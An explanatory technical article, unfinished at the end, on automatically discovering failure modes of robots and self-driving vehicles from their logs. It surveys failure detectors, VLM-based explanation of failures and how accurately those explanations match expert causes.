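# Discovering the failure modes of robots and self-driving vehicles from their logs without human labels

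## What failure-mode discovery from logs is

Failure-mode discovery sorts the recorded failures of a robot or self-driving vehicle into a small number of recurring kinds and attaches a likely explanation to each. The failures are recorded in logs, which contain the machine's camera images, other sensor data, internal states, commands and software messages from a run. Suppose a company has several hundred short clips from its cars' logs, each ending in a collision. Its engineers can work on only a few problems at a time, so they want to know which ones account for most of the collisions. They could watch every clip, make up categories as they go and keep a tally. In the newer approach, large pretrained AI models do this instead, writing an explanation for each clip and then grouping the explanations.

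*Enhancing Robot Safety via MLLM-Based Semantic Interpretation of Failure Data* (Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal, 2025) is the fullest example of this approach, applied to dashcam footage of crashes and to a robot that drives around offices. The first version (June 2025) and the third (March 2026) differ enough that a figure from the paper is hard to interpret without knowing which version it came from.

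### Failures, modes and causes

A failure is a run, or a moment in a run, in which the system broke a safety or task requirement, so the number of failures in a log depends on the requirement. *What Matters for Designing Reliable Systems*, by Thierauf and Scheutz, studied 445 deployments of Sentry, a deep-sea autonomous underwater vehicle. The study found failures in 192 deployments (43%) when any departure from the dive plan counted as a failure, but in 24 when only aborted missions counted.

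A collision is also not always a failure of the vehicle that recorded it. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded by American car insurers, identified 159 crashes of automated vehicles that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. The automated vehicle was, or may have been, the main contributor to 23 of them. If another driver hits a robotaxi from behind at a red light, the log shows a collision even though the robotaxi's software may have met all its requirements.

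A failure mode is a kind of failure that recurs across many runs. It can be defined by behaviour alone. *FailureSpot* (2026), a study of failure detection in robots that handle objects, describes three: the robot repeats the same grasp without making progress, the gripper settles into a nearly fixed pose, or the arm keeps making large movements that do not advance the task. These descriptions do not identify the cause. A gripper might stall because the camera has lost sight of the object, or because the robot was never shown an object of that shape.

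A hypothesised cause is an explanation that a person or a model has inferred from the log but nobody has tested, such as "it followed too closely" for a car that ran into the one ahead. The same footage might also fit a late detection of the car ahead or a delayed brake command, and each of these would need a different repair. To verify a cause, an engineer changes the suspected factor, runs the situation again and checks whether the failure still occurs. Recordings alone seldom allow this. Thierauf and Scheutz hold that working out causes generally requires live debugging access to the machine, which their dive reports could not provide.

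One label can combine an observation with a hypothesis about its cause. Gupta and colleagues give the example of a mode named "Rear-End Collisions: Insufficient Following Distance". Anyone who watches the clips can confirm the rear-end collisions, but it remains a hypothesis, though a plausible one, that the short following distance caused them.

### The task as a formula

The June 2025 version starts from a collection of failures:

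$$D = \{o^n_{1:K}\}_{n=1}^{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of recorded failures and $n$ is the number of a particular one. Each consists of $K$ observations in order of time, usually camera images, and $o^n_{1:K}$ stands for the whole sequence from the first observation to the last. The last, $o^n_K$, shows the failure itself, for instance the moment of impact. The task is to build a system $H$ that turns this collection into a set of modes:

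$$H: D \mapsto \{C_l = (s_l, D_l)\}_{l=1}^{L}$$

$L$ is the number of modes and $C_l$ is the mode with number $l$. It has a name or summary in ordinary language, $s_l$, and a set of member clips, $D_l$, drawn from $D$. Each mode also carries a short description, some keywords and a frequency, which is the number of member clips divided by the number of failures:

$$f_l = \frac{|D_l|}{N}$$

If 70 clips out of 200 belong to a mode, its frequency is 0.35. A clip that fits no mode becomes an outlier, so the frequencies can add up to less than one. In the June 2025 version, the grouping model also estimates each frequency as it proposes the modes, before any clips are assigned to them. These estimates may differ from the frequencies counted later.

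The frequency is a share of the failures in the collection. It does not measure how often the vehicle fails per mile, because $D$ contains neither mileage nor successful runs. For the same reason, a high frequency does not by itself show that a circumstance contributes to failure. If a tenth of the crash clips show low sun, we would need to compare that with the share of ordinary driving that happens in low sun, and $D$ does not include ordinary driving.

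The formula also does not specify what makes one set of modes better than another. A single mode called "collision" would satisfy it, and so would a separate mode for every clip, but neither would help anyone choose a repair. In their March 2026 version, Gupta and colleagues accept that a collection has no single canonical taxonomy (a set of named modes with their descriptions and frequencies) and that different ways of clustering may give different views of the same data.

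### What "without human labels" and "uncurated" mean

Gupta and colleagues call their method completely unsupervised. Nobody tells the models which kinds of failure exist or labels a clip with its cause or category. But every clip must end with a failure, so someone or something has to identify the failures first and mark when they happen. A simulator can do this with almost no effort, because the software can register each collision as it happens. People did it for the dashcam footage, which took a great deal of work.

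That footage comes from a public collection which Moura, Zhu and Zvitia (2025), in *Nexar Dashcam Collision Prediction Dataset and Challenge*, put together at the dashcam company Nexar. The cameras saved a video whenever a motion sensor picked up hard braking or sudden acceleration. Annotators reviewed hundreds of thousands of these videos and marked each as a collision, a near-collision or normal driving. For the first two kinds, ten annotators each marked the time of the event, and Nexar took the median. It then kept only clips in which the event was visible, involved cars or trucks, and threatened or struck the front of the recording car. From what remained it drew 400 collisions, 350 near-collisions and 750 clips of normal driving at random. (Gupta and colleagues describe all 1,500 clips as collisions or near-misses, which does not match Nexar's own account. The March 2026 version elsewhere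 mentions datasets of approximately 700 trajectories, and that sits much better with 750.)

Gupta and colleagues call their failure logs "uncurated", meaning only that nobody sorted the failures by kind or cause before the models processed them. The logs are not an untouched sample of what goes wrong on the road, and this affects the results. Rear-end collisions from following too closely form the largest mode in the June 2025 taxonomy, at 35%, but Nexar's filter keeps only impacts at the front of the recording car, so clips in which another driver hit it from behind were removed before the analysis began. The filter should also have removed collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and stationary objects, yet the taxonomy includes a mode for failures to detect pedestrians and cyclists, at 4%. Perhaps some such clips slipped through, or perhaps the models attributed a collision between two cars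 to a pedestrian. Gupta and colleagues use crashes by human drivers as a stand-in because no large public collection of failures by autonomous vehicles exists.

Researchers also use human labels to check the output. For one set of robot failures, the March 2026 version compares the discovered modes with eight that experts had defined.

### Why manual review is the bottleneck

The IIHS study illustrates what reading failures by hand involves. Companies that operate automated vehicles in the United States must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and most reports include a short narrative. Teoh and two colleagues began with 1,692 records from July 2021 to December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The three then coded the narratives for crash type, whether the automation was driving, whether the crash happened on a public road, whether the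 automated vehicle was the main contributor, and whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They accepted a code if at least two of them agreed, and discussed the rest. After exclusions, 736 crashes remained for analysis. They concluded that the method is "unsustainable" as fleets and incidents grow.

NHTSA's figures support this. Espeland (2026) reports in *Crash Scenarios Involving Supervised Automation (Human Factors Concerns for L2-L5)* that a team of analysts at the agency reviewed 1,493 crashes from July 2021 to June 2025. Among light vehicles, the number rose from 148 in 2022 to 495 in 2024, and there were 434 in the first half of 2025. Since June 2025 companies have not had to report the most trivial damage, which Teoh and colleagues expect could cut the number of records drastically. But that helps only people who read government crash reports. A company's engineers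 also care about minor scrapes and near-misses, and they start from the log itself. Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* that the log of an autonomous haulage truck can run to gigabytes for a few minutes of driving. The IIHS researchers asked easier questions than an engineer would, because they were not looking for causes in the software, and the work was still too slow.

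The Sentry taxonomy falls between hand-coding and automatic discovery. It categorises the reports that Sentry's operators write about every dive, which condense 12 to 24 hours of operation into a paragraph. Thierauf and Scheutz defined the categories themselves, along three dimensions. The cause of a failure could be hardware, software, the environment or human error. Its condition included whether it was constant or intermittent and which state of the vehicle or its surroundings accompanied it. Its effect could be to abort the mission, divert it from the plan, or degrade the vehicle without yet visibly changing its behaviour. Two language models then sorted the reports. They agreed fully on 264 of 387 categorisations, and the authors settled the other 123 by hand. Nearly a third of the decisions therefore needed a person, even with human summaries as input and categories fixed in advance.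 Discovery from logs tries to do without both, which makes it easier to scale but harder to trust.

### Falsification and anomaly detection

Engineers have long searched for failures on purpose, in simulation, and the name for this is falsification. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) defines it as finding

$$\mathbf{x} \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi$$

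where $\mathbf{x}$ is a sequence of disturbances over time (a gust of wind, say, or a pedestrian who steps out), $f(\mathbf{x})$ is what the system does in response, and $\psi$ is the specification, the set of acceptable outcomes. A falsifier produces failures. Failure-mode discovery begins with a pile of failures and asks what they have in common, a job that, as Gupta and colleagues observe, falsification usually leaves to a person. The two can work in sequence. The office robot's collisions came from a simulator, and nothing in the formula for $D$ depends on whether the crashes were real.

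Anomaly detection flags whatever is unusual, which may not be a failure. A horse and cart at the roadside is rare, for example, but a car may pass it safely. A bigger problem for finding failures this way is that their causes can be common. The office robot repeatedly drove into blank walls, which are common in office buildings.

### The building blocks and the five steps

A robot's policy is the program, usually a trained neural network, that turns observations into actions. The office robot's policy works with a conventional controller to turn camera images, the robot's speed and a goal position into acceleration commands. If the robot mistakes a glass door for open space, the fault may lie in the network's learned weights, and an engineer can't trace it to a line of code. That is one reason to study failures through what can be observed from outside the network.

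A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and answers in text. Because its developers trained it on vast amounts of material from the internet, it can describe a street or a corridor and suggest what went wrong there without training on data from that particular robot. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and called such systems multimodal large language models (MLLMs).

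An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, computed so that similar items lie close together. The usual measure of closeness for two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The numerator multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and the denominator divides out their lengths. "Hit the car in front" and "rear-ended the lead vehicle" should score high although they share hardly any words. Similarity of this sort is a blunt instrument for causes, since two clips of the same wet junction can also lie close together when the cars in them crashed for different reasons.

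The process has five steps: find, explain, group, test and act. People or a detector find the failures in the raw logs and mark when each occurred. A VLM explains each failure by inferring a cause from the clip. A language model, or an algorithm that works on embeddings, groups the clips into modes. Engineers test the suspected cause of a mode by changing it and re-running the failure. Then they act, for example by collecting training data for the situations in which the policy fails, or by giving a monitor on the vehicle a list of modes to watch for. Gupta and colleagues automate the explaining and grouping. They assume the failures have already been found, and they act on the groups without testing the suspected causes. In the March 2026 version of their paper, they concede that a VLM may produce plausible but wrong explanations, and they leave causal validation to future work.

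## Finding the failures in raw logs

Most of what a robot or a car records is uneventful, so even a good failure detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a fleet has stored 1,000,000 clips, and 100 of them contain a real failure. A detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless clips (its false-positive rate). It flags 90 failures, along with 1% of the other 999,900 clips, which is 9,999. The share of flagged clips that are real failures, called precision, is

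$$\frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} = \frac{90}{10{,}089} \approx 0.9\%$$

A reviewer who spent a minute on each flagged clip would need 168 hours to find 90 failures. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 harmless clips.

Checking the 10,089 flagged clips with a second detector can raise precision. If that detector had the same two rates as the first and made unrelated mistakes, 81 failures and about 100 false alarms would remain, and precision would rise to 45%. In practice, two detectors often make mistakes on the same clips, so the gain is usually smaller.

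Rarity matters much less in a laboratory, where a robot may fail half of its attempts. Several of the results below come from such laboratories, and the same false-positive rates would be a serious problem in a fleet's logs, where failures are much rarer.

### Contact, braking and human takeover

The simplest detectors rely on physical events. A force sensor registers contact, an accelerometer registers hard braking, and a test car's software records when a human driver takes over. Searching every log for these events takes little computation, but each detector misses many failures. A force sensor doesn't register near-misses. A braking threshold can't distinguish a car that reacted late from one that stopped well for a child who ran into the road, and it registers nothing when a car should have braked but didn't. Nexar's dashcams used a trigger of this kind, which is why their videos needed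 so much sorting by hand.

A takeover provides more information, because a person decided that the machine needed help. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) classified the causes of more than 2,500 takeovers, or disengagements, from California's 2021 reports. The study also used public videos of test drives that show an in-car screen displaying what the software perceives. A viewer can compare this display with the street and notice, for example, that a cyclist is missing from the screen, even if nobody takes over.

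*Mutual Benefit* (2024), which argues for sharing autonomous vehicle data with the public, says safety drivers need to log even failures that don't immediately affect the driving. For example, a car may misjudge its own position or detect objects that are not there. A driverless robotaxi has nobody in the driver's seat to log these failures or take over.

Telemetry, the non-image part of a log, can reveal failures that begin outside the driving software. *AlphaTruck* (2026) describes an off-road vehicle whose software checks for corrupted sensor data and slow updates, and also logs voltage, current, motor speed, temperature and link quality. An overheated component or a weak connection can cause behavior that looks like a bad decision by the policy. Telemetry can also miss failures, since a vehicle can drive into a wall while all these readings are normal.

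### Disagreement between two estimates

A detector can compare two estimates of the same thing and flag the moments when they differ. The AlphaTruck team compares positions by plotting the path that the vehicle's software estimated and precise satellite positions on the same map. *Failing to Learn* (2017) applied the idea to object detection by looking for inconsistencies over time and between the two images of a stereo camera. If the software detects a car in one frame and loses it in the next, one of the two results is probably wrong. The method finds errors in unlabelled recordings and takes about 5 milliseconds per frame, fast enough to run while driving.

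The second estimate can be much better than the first if a company computes it later. Onboard perception must finish in a fraction of a second using only the frames recorded so far, whereas an offline model can be larger and can also use later frames. If the offline model tracks a pedestrian from 60 metres away but she first appears in the car's own output at 20 metres, the onboard system probably detected her late.

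A simulator can provide an exact reference for checking driving software. *A machine learning environment for evaluating autonomous driving software* (2020) describes a detector that compares the software's estimate with the simulator's true state and saves the recent history of both when they conflict. For example, the two conflict if the software outputs "safe to drive" after a collision.

Many disagreements are harmless. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), a method for estimating the mean time between failures, counts a perception error as relevant only if it flips the planning system's assessment of safety. Suppose a car needs a gap of 40 metres to follow another safely, and it overestimates the gap by 3 metres. If the true gap is 50 metres, the error doesn't affect the safety assessment, but if the true gap is 38 metres, the car measures 41 and the planner accepts an unsafe gap. A filter like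 this should remove a lot of false alarms, but it needs a rule for what counts as safe in each situation, and following another car is one of the easier situations to write a rule for.

Engineers can also run a new policy on old logs and compare its output with what the human driver did. The average difference is a poor guide to how well the policy drives. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) describes two models with similar average errors, one of which completed most of its trials while the other crashed in every one. A single large steering error in a turn can cause a crash while hardly changing the average.

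Large deviations from the human's path are not a reliable sign of failure either. *The NVIDIA PilotNet Experiments* (2020), on a network that steers from camera images, found that this test can fail on wide roads or when the human was off-centre. The team instead labelled the lane boundaries in every frame of its test recordings and flagged a failure when a simulated wheel touched one. *DriveCritic* (2025) also points out that other road users in a replayed log do not react to the new policy, so some of its failures will never occur in the replay.

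All these comparisons depend on at least one of the two estimates being right. If both the onboard and offline models miss a glass wall, their estimates will match and the comparison will not flag the failure.

### Waymo's Critic

A company can train a model to recognise bad driving instead of writing rules for it. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, a December 2025 blog post by the robotaxi company Waymo, describes a system for this called the Critic. Waymo adapts one large model, the Waymo Foundation Model, to drive, simulate traffic and evaluate the driving. These "teacher" models are too big to process hundreds of millions of miles, so Waymo trains smaller "student" models to imitate them.

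The Critic's teachers analyse driving behaviour, produce the signals that its students learn from, and automatically build evaluation datasets. The students then search the driving logs for interesting or problematic scenes and give feedback on how well the car drove.

When the Critic flags suboptimal driving, Waymo generates a better way to handle the same event and uses it as training data. It then tests the improved system in simulation and uses the Critic to verify the fix. This probably saves a lot of reviewing. But if the Critic doesn't detect some kind of bad driving, neither the search for failures nor the check on the repair will catch it. The driving system, the simulator and the Critic also share a foundation model, which could give them some of the same blind spots.

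Waymo publishes no error rates for the Critic in that post and does not explain how much its training relies on human judgements. According to Waymo's August 2026 post, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, the Critic looks for problems ranging from safety issues and traffic violations to rough turns and uncomfortable braking. It examines the millions of miles that the cars drive each week, as well as tens of billions in simulation. Waymo also uses feedback from riders and communities to find things to improve.

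The August post still contains no error rates. It mentions expert human judgement in deciding whether a system is ready for deployment, but not in training the Critic. Error rates matter at this scale because if the Critic wrongly flagged one mile in a thousand, it would raise a thousand false alarms every million miles. Outsiders can't tell whether the true rate is higher or lower, and they know even less about the failures the Critic misses.

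### Monitoring the policy's own outputs

The signals so far come mostly from the vehicle's behaviour and surroundings. A policy's planned actions can also show that something is going wrong. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes Sentinel, a monitor that he and his colleagues first published in 2024. It needs a description of the task and a small set of successful runs, but no examples of failure. (Monitors that watch for failure modes engineers have already discovered are a different tool, which belongs with the repairs.)

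Sentinel divides failures into two kinds. In erratic failures, the policy keeps switching between plans, such as passing an obstacle on the left, then on the right, then on the left again. In the other kind, the policy is consistent but makes no progress on the task, as when a robot stalls or puts an object in the wrong place.

To catch erratic behaviour, Sentinel uses the way many robot policies plan. The policy predicts the next $h$ actions, the robot carries out the first $k$, and the policy then plans again. The old and new plans overlap for $h-k$ actions, and in a healthy run they should roughly agree. Because these policies are random to some degree, Sentinel compares whole distributions of possible actions and adds up the differences over the run:

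$$\eta_t = \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \hat{D}\left(\bar{\pi}_{ik}, \tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}\right), \qquad t = jk$$

Here $\bar{\pi}_{ik}$ is the policy's distribution at step $ik$ over the overlapping actions, and $\tilde{\pi}_{(i+1)k}$ is its distribution over the same actions when it planned again $k$ steps later. $\hat{D}$ measures how far apart the two distributions are. Sentinel raises an alarm once the running total $\eta_t$ passes a threshold. Agia sets the threshold so that about 95% of the successful runs stay below it.

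To catch stalled progress, Sentinel prompts a VLM with the video so far, the task description, the elapsed time and the time limit, and the VLM classifies whether the robot is failing. The VLM needs video. In one simulated box-closing task, OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged every successful run as a failure when it was given only a single image.

The two detectors complement each other. In simulated tests where the robot mostly failed by making no progress, the consistency check alone caught 44% of failures, and the two together caught 93%. In 10 successful and 10 failed runs of a real robot pushing a chair, the consistency check caught 8 failures with one false alarm, and the VLM caught 9 with none. Together they caught all 10, with one false alarm. One false alarm in ten successes is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to over 40%, so the experiment is weak evidence of how Sentinel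 would do on a fleet's logs. The threshold allows false alarms on up to 5% of runs similar to the calibration runs, or up to 50,000 in a million.

The same experiments show that an unusual run can still succeed. When Agia and his colleagues changed the size of the box, the robot succeeded in 41% of trials. Three detectors that measured how far the robot's observations lay from those in earlier successful runs flagged all of these successes, while the best version of the consistency check flagged only 7%.

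Agia acknowledges that the two kinds of failure Sentinel looks for may not cover everything, and that it isn't guaranteed to catch a failure. Sentinel also runs during deployment, and ordinary logs record only the action the robot took. To use it on old recordings, engineers would need to have stored many sampled actions per step, or they would have to run the policy again on the recorded observations.

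### Looking inside the network

In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) monitor the numbers inside the policy's neural network. Each number mixes many things, which makes it hard to interpret directly, so they train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the numbers as a much longer list in which almost every entry is zero. For one of the policies they tested, about 50 of the 16,384 entries are nonzero at a time.

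Many entries then correspond to a single recognisable fact, such as "the gripper is near the bowl" or "the gripper will close next". The team names an entry only if the fact is true at least 90% of the time the entry is strongly active, and keeps the name only if this also holds on runs not used to choose it. A simple statistical model then learns from successful and failed runs how these entries behave in failures. For example, if the "close next" entry is active while the "near the bowl" entry is not, the policy may be about to close the gripper too early. The method requires access to the network, labels for the facts (which a simulator or automatic measurements can supply) and a record of which runs failed.

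Ahmed and colleagues report results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. On LIBERO-Spatial, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects, the AUROC was 1.00. A monitor that used the network's raw numbers also scored 1.00, so this result doesn't show an advantage for the sparse features.

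AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare failures are. The detector in the example at the start of this section would have an AUROC of about 0.95, even though its precision is under 1%.

A physical robot tried to put a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot, failing 11 times and succeeding 8 times. The main monitor scored only 0.70 on these runs. The best of several variants scored 0.84, with a 95% interval from 0.64 to 1.00, and caught 8 of the 11 failures with one false alarm. The team fixed the list of variants in advance but picked the best one afterwards, which biases the 0.84 score somewhat upward. On a second task, stacking cups, the best variant scored 0.70, and its interval included chance.

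Ahmed and colleagues blame the gap on short recordings. The operator stopped each failing attempt about two seconds after it went wrong, so only 9 to 14% of its frames showed the failure. In the simulated runs of one policy, which continued to the time limit, the figure was 64 to 66%. To check whether the small number of attempts could be the reason, they cut the simulated data to the same number of runs as on the robot, and the median score was still between 0.86 and 1.00.

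That is decent evidence that the small number of attempts isn't the main cause, but it doesn't establish that short recordings are. The simulated runs in this check came from a different policy, and the real world differs from simulation in many other ways. A more direct test would cut the simulated recordings off two seconds after the failure began and see whether the score fell as far. Still, the result suggests that it's worth recording for a while after a failure starts, if that is safe.

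An alarm is also more reliable than the explanation that comes with it. A language model wrote a short diagnosis from the active features, and the diagnosis was right about the type of failure in 15 of 48 simulated cases for one policy and 3 of 8 on the stove task.

### Searching with a written query

Engineers who already know what they are looking for can search the logs for it, which is called scenario mining. In recent systems, the query can be an ordinary sentence such as "a truck cuts off a car, causing the car to brake abruptly". *SMc2f* (Chen and Greer, 2026) narrows the search in three stages. First, a model that embeds images and text in the same space compares the query with three-second windows of video and keeps the five closest. Next, a language model, given earlier successful programs as examples, writes a small program that checks the recorded paths of nearby vehicles and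 pedestrians for the described event. Finally, another model ranks the paths the program found by how well they fit the query.

They tested the system on a benchmark of 10,000 queries over 1,000 logs, each 15 seconds long, from the public driving dataset Argoverse 2. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 75.89 out of 100 for determining whether a log contains the described event, compared with 62.71 for RefAV, the earlier system it builds on. On a stricter measure that also requires the right objects at the right times, it scored 53.12, compared with RefAV's 40.17.

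The search is still slow. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, one query on one log took 24.4 seconds on a single graphics processor. At that rate, a query over a million such logs would take about nine months, although the work is easy to divide among machines.

Two limits matter more for finding failures. The program works on the output of a perception system, so if that system missed a pedestrian, the program has no path to check. And a described event is not necessarily a failure, since the car may have handled the truck well.

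Waymo's public collection of rare driving situations, *WOD-E2E* (2025), also has the second limit. It contains 4,021 driving segments, about 12 hours in total, of situations that occur with a frequency below 0.03%. If that is a share of clips, a million clips would contain fewer than 300 of them. The supplement to the conference version, *WOD-E2E* (2026), sorts the segments into 11 clusters, including construction zones, cyclists and cars that cut in. The dataset is useful for testing how a new policy handles hard situations, but the clusters describe the situations, not what the policy got wrong in them. Queries and predefined clusters find only what someone thought to look for, while failure-mode discovery aims to find problems that nobody had listed.

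### Failures that trip no signal

Some failures involve no contact, no hard braking and no disagreement between models. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, a sharply critical opinion piece, Koopman discusses robotaxis that drove past school buses while children were getting on or off, which he calls one of the most clear-cut road safety violations there is. A car may do this while moving smoothly, detecting everything around it correctly and hitting nobody. The school district in Austin, Texas, pressed Waymo to stop operating near the buses, and Koopman writes that incidents continued week after week. Neither of Waymo's posts mentions the school buses, so we can't tell from them whether the Critic flagged any of these incidents.

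Yarin and Anand (2026), who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, argue more broadly in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong for the people in or near the car without any collision. Such a failure may leave no trace in the vehicle's sensor data unless someone complains.

Failures without a signal never enter the collection that the later steps explain and group. In the example of a million clips, the detector misses 10 of the 100 failures, and misses are rarely spread evenly over the kinds of failure. If those 10 include every case of a car passing a school bus, the taxonomy will lack that failure mode, however good the explaining and grouping are. People could look for missed failures by watching a random sample of the clips that the detector did not flag, but with 10 failures among 989,911 clips, they would have to watch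 about 99,000 on average for each one they found.

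## Inferring why a recorded run failed

Once people or a detector have found a failure and marked when it happened, a VLM can use some frames from the clip and a written prompt to produce a short description of the run and a suspected cause. The next step usually groups these written causes, not the videos, so repeated mistakes by the VLM can distort the totals for whole failure modes.

### Choosing the frames

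A dashcam video in the Nexar collection lasts about 40 seconds and contains roughly 1,200 frames, most of them nearly identical to the frame before. A VLM can process only a limited amount of input at once, so the system has to leave out most of the frames. In the June 2025 version of their paper, Gupta and colleagues used the last part of each clip, up to the failure, and sampled it at a fixed, reduced rate.

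The March 2026 version, retitled *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, also uses frames from after the failure and skips any frame that looks too much like one already kept. It measures similarity with CLIP, a model that turns images into embeddings, and $\text{sim}(i,j)$ is the cosine between the embeddings of frames $i$ and $j$.

The system always keeps the failure frame and starts from there. It first moves backward in time and keeps the nearest earlier frame whose similarity to the last kept frame, $i_m$, is below a threshold $\tau$:

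$$i_{m+1} = \max\{\,j < i_m : \text{sim}(j, i_m) < \tau\,\}$$

It repeats this until no frame in a fixed window around the failure qualifies. It then returns to the failure frame, moves forward in the same way, and puts the kept frames in chronological order.

Suppose a robot is carrying a pot to a sink and drops it in frame 4 of 6. With a threshold of 0.90 and some invented similarities, the selection goes like this:

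| Direction | Frames compared | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backward | 3 and 4 | 0.95 | skip frame 3 |
| Backward | 2 and 4 | 0.84 | keep frame 2 |
| Backward | 1 and 2 | 0.93 | skip frame 1 |
| Forward | 5 and 4 | 0.81 | keep frame 5 |
| Forward | 6 and 5 | 0.97 | skip frame 6 |

The VLM receives frames 2, 4 and 5. The system had skipped frame 3, so it compared frame 4 with frame 2. This comparison matters when a scene changes slowly. If frames 2 and 3 have a similarity of 0.93, every neighbouring pair before the drop is above the threshold, so a rule that compared only neighbours would keep no frames from the run-up to the failure.

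Gupta and colleagues compared this method with sampling one frame every one, two or four seconds. On 30 videos of a real robot, the VLM's explanation agreed with an expert's in 57% of cases with the new method and in at most 43% with a fixed rate. On 100 simulated videos, the figures were 76% and at most 69%. The gap on the real videos is four videos, so the evidence is modest. Sampling more often didn't help in simulation, where agreement was 66% with one frame per second and 69% with one every four seconds.

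CLIP's embedding represents the whole image, which could be a problem when the important detail is small. If a gripper closes a centimetre short of a handle, very little of the image changes, and the system may skip the frame that shows it. On a moving car, the view changes all the time, so the system may keep many frames of passing scenery.

Cropping the images can help VLMs with small details. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well VLMs distinguish failed robot attempts from successful ones. In one experiment, Google's Gemini 3 Flash first chose the part of the image that would show whether the attempt had succeeded, then judged the cropped video. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on failures and on successes, rose from 0.773 to 0.797. Cropping corrected 223 judgements but made 160 correct ones wrong, so it sometimes removed something the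 model needed.

A system can also choose frames without knowing when the failure happened. *F4R* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that diagnoses a robot arm's failures and retrains the arm. The system records each run with a fixed camera and one on the robot's wrist, and finds up to ten moments when the picture changes most. It takes a window from about four seconds before each moment to six seconds after, and arranges up to 24 pairs of images from that window in a numbered grid. Another grid shows only the start and end of the run, because an object can end up in the wrong place without any sudden movement.

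The VLM then looks for the earliest visible mistake and treats later ones as consequences. If a robot grasps a cup badly and drops it ten seconds later, the bad grasp is more useful to know about than the drop. A method that selects frames from a fixed window around the drop could miss the grasp, and the VLM would have to explain the drop using only the selected frames.

### What the prompt assumes

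The June 2025 driving prompt asks the VLM to describe the car's trajectory, "knowing that it undergoes a collision", and then to give the "visual semantic reason behind its failure". It also asks the VLM to consider nearby objects, other vehicles and the conditions. Asking for a description first is a form of chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The hope is that the model will then base the cause on what it has described. Gupta and colleagues used almost the same prompt for the office robot.

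The prompt's wording restricts the VLM's answers. A late brake command doesn't appear in dashcam footage, so a VLM that must give a visual reason will probably name something else, such as a wet road. The phrase "its failure" implies that the recording car did something wrong, even if another driver ran a red light. The prompt doesn't mention that the VLM can answer that the images don't show the cause. If any of the clips were near-collisions, the prompt also wrongly stated that a crash had happened.

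A robot's log can contain false failures too. *On Agentic Manipulation Policies* (2026) examines every failure recorded for two versions of a robot control system on RoboLab-120, a benchmark of 120 manipulation tasks. It compares the final scene with the benchmark's rules for success and reviews the system's execution trace, its measurements and the code that scored each task. Faults in the benchmark caused 121 of 173 failures (70%) when the underlying model was Gemini 4 Argon and 135 of 206 (66%) when it was Claude Opus 5.5. A VLM given only images of these runs and told that the robot had failed would probably have attributed most of the failures to the robot. A system that explains failures should at least be able to answer that nothing seems to have gone wrong.

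Yu and colleagues also tell the VLM in the prompt that the run failed, after a separate program has checked whether the robot completed the task. But their VLM can answer "uncertain" when asked which operation failed and how, and it must cite the frame numbers that support its diagnosis, so a reviewer can look at two or three images instead of the whole video. The VLM also reports a confidence score, which Yu and colleagues caution is not a calibrated probability.

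For robots that handle objects, Gupta and colleagues give the VLM the task and the plan of actions that the robot executed. Suppose the task is to boil water and the final frame shows an empty pot on a hot stove. If the plan never included filling the pot, the planner made the mistake. If it did, the robot failed to carry out that step. The final image is the same in both cases, but an engineer would repair different parts of the system.

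This extra information should help a lot with planning errors, which can look like smooth behaviour on video. It's hard to say how much, because the published comparisons vary the model and the frames but not the plan. For a self-driving car, the planned path could similarly show whether the plan was to pass a cyclist with half a metre to spare, or the car drifted from a path that left more room. Nexar's dashcam videos come from cars with human drivers, so they contain no such plan.

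### How often the explanations are right

Gupta and colleagues tested single explanations on RoboFail, a public collection of failed kitchen tasks. It contains 100 simulated videos covering 10 tasks and 30 videos of a real robot arm covering 7 tasks. Each video comes with the time of the failure and a cause written by an expert. A language model, used as a judge, decided whether the VLM's explanation meant the same thing as the expert's.

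They also compared the text of the two explanations automatically, using the cosine similarity of the explanations' embeddings and ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, even if other words come in between.

| Model | Judge, simulated | Judge, real | Cosine, real | ROUGE-L, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 57% | 0.628 | 0.342 |
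| OpenAI o4-mini | 46% | 37% | 0.677 | 0.364 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 26% | 33% | 0.689 | 0.357 |
| Cosmos-Reason1-7B | 20% | 13% | 0.693 | 0.229 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 10% | 10% | 0.631 | 0.266 |

The judge marked even the best model wrong on about a quarter of the simulated failures and more than two-fifths of the real ones. Because there were so few real videos, the model's 57% accuracy on them is compatible with a true rate from about 39% to 73%. The estimate for simulated failures is more precise, with a range of roughly 67% to 83%.

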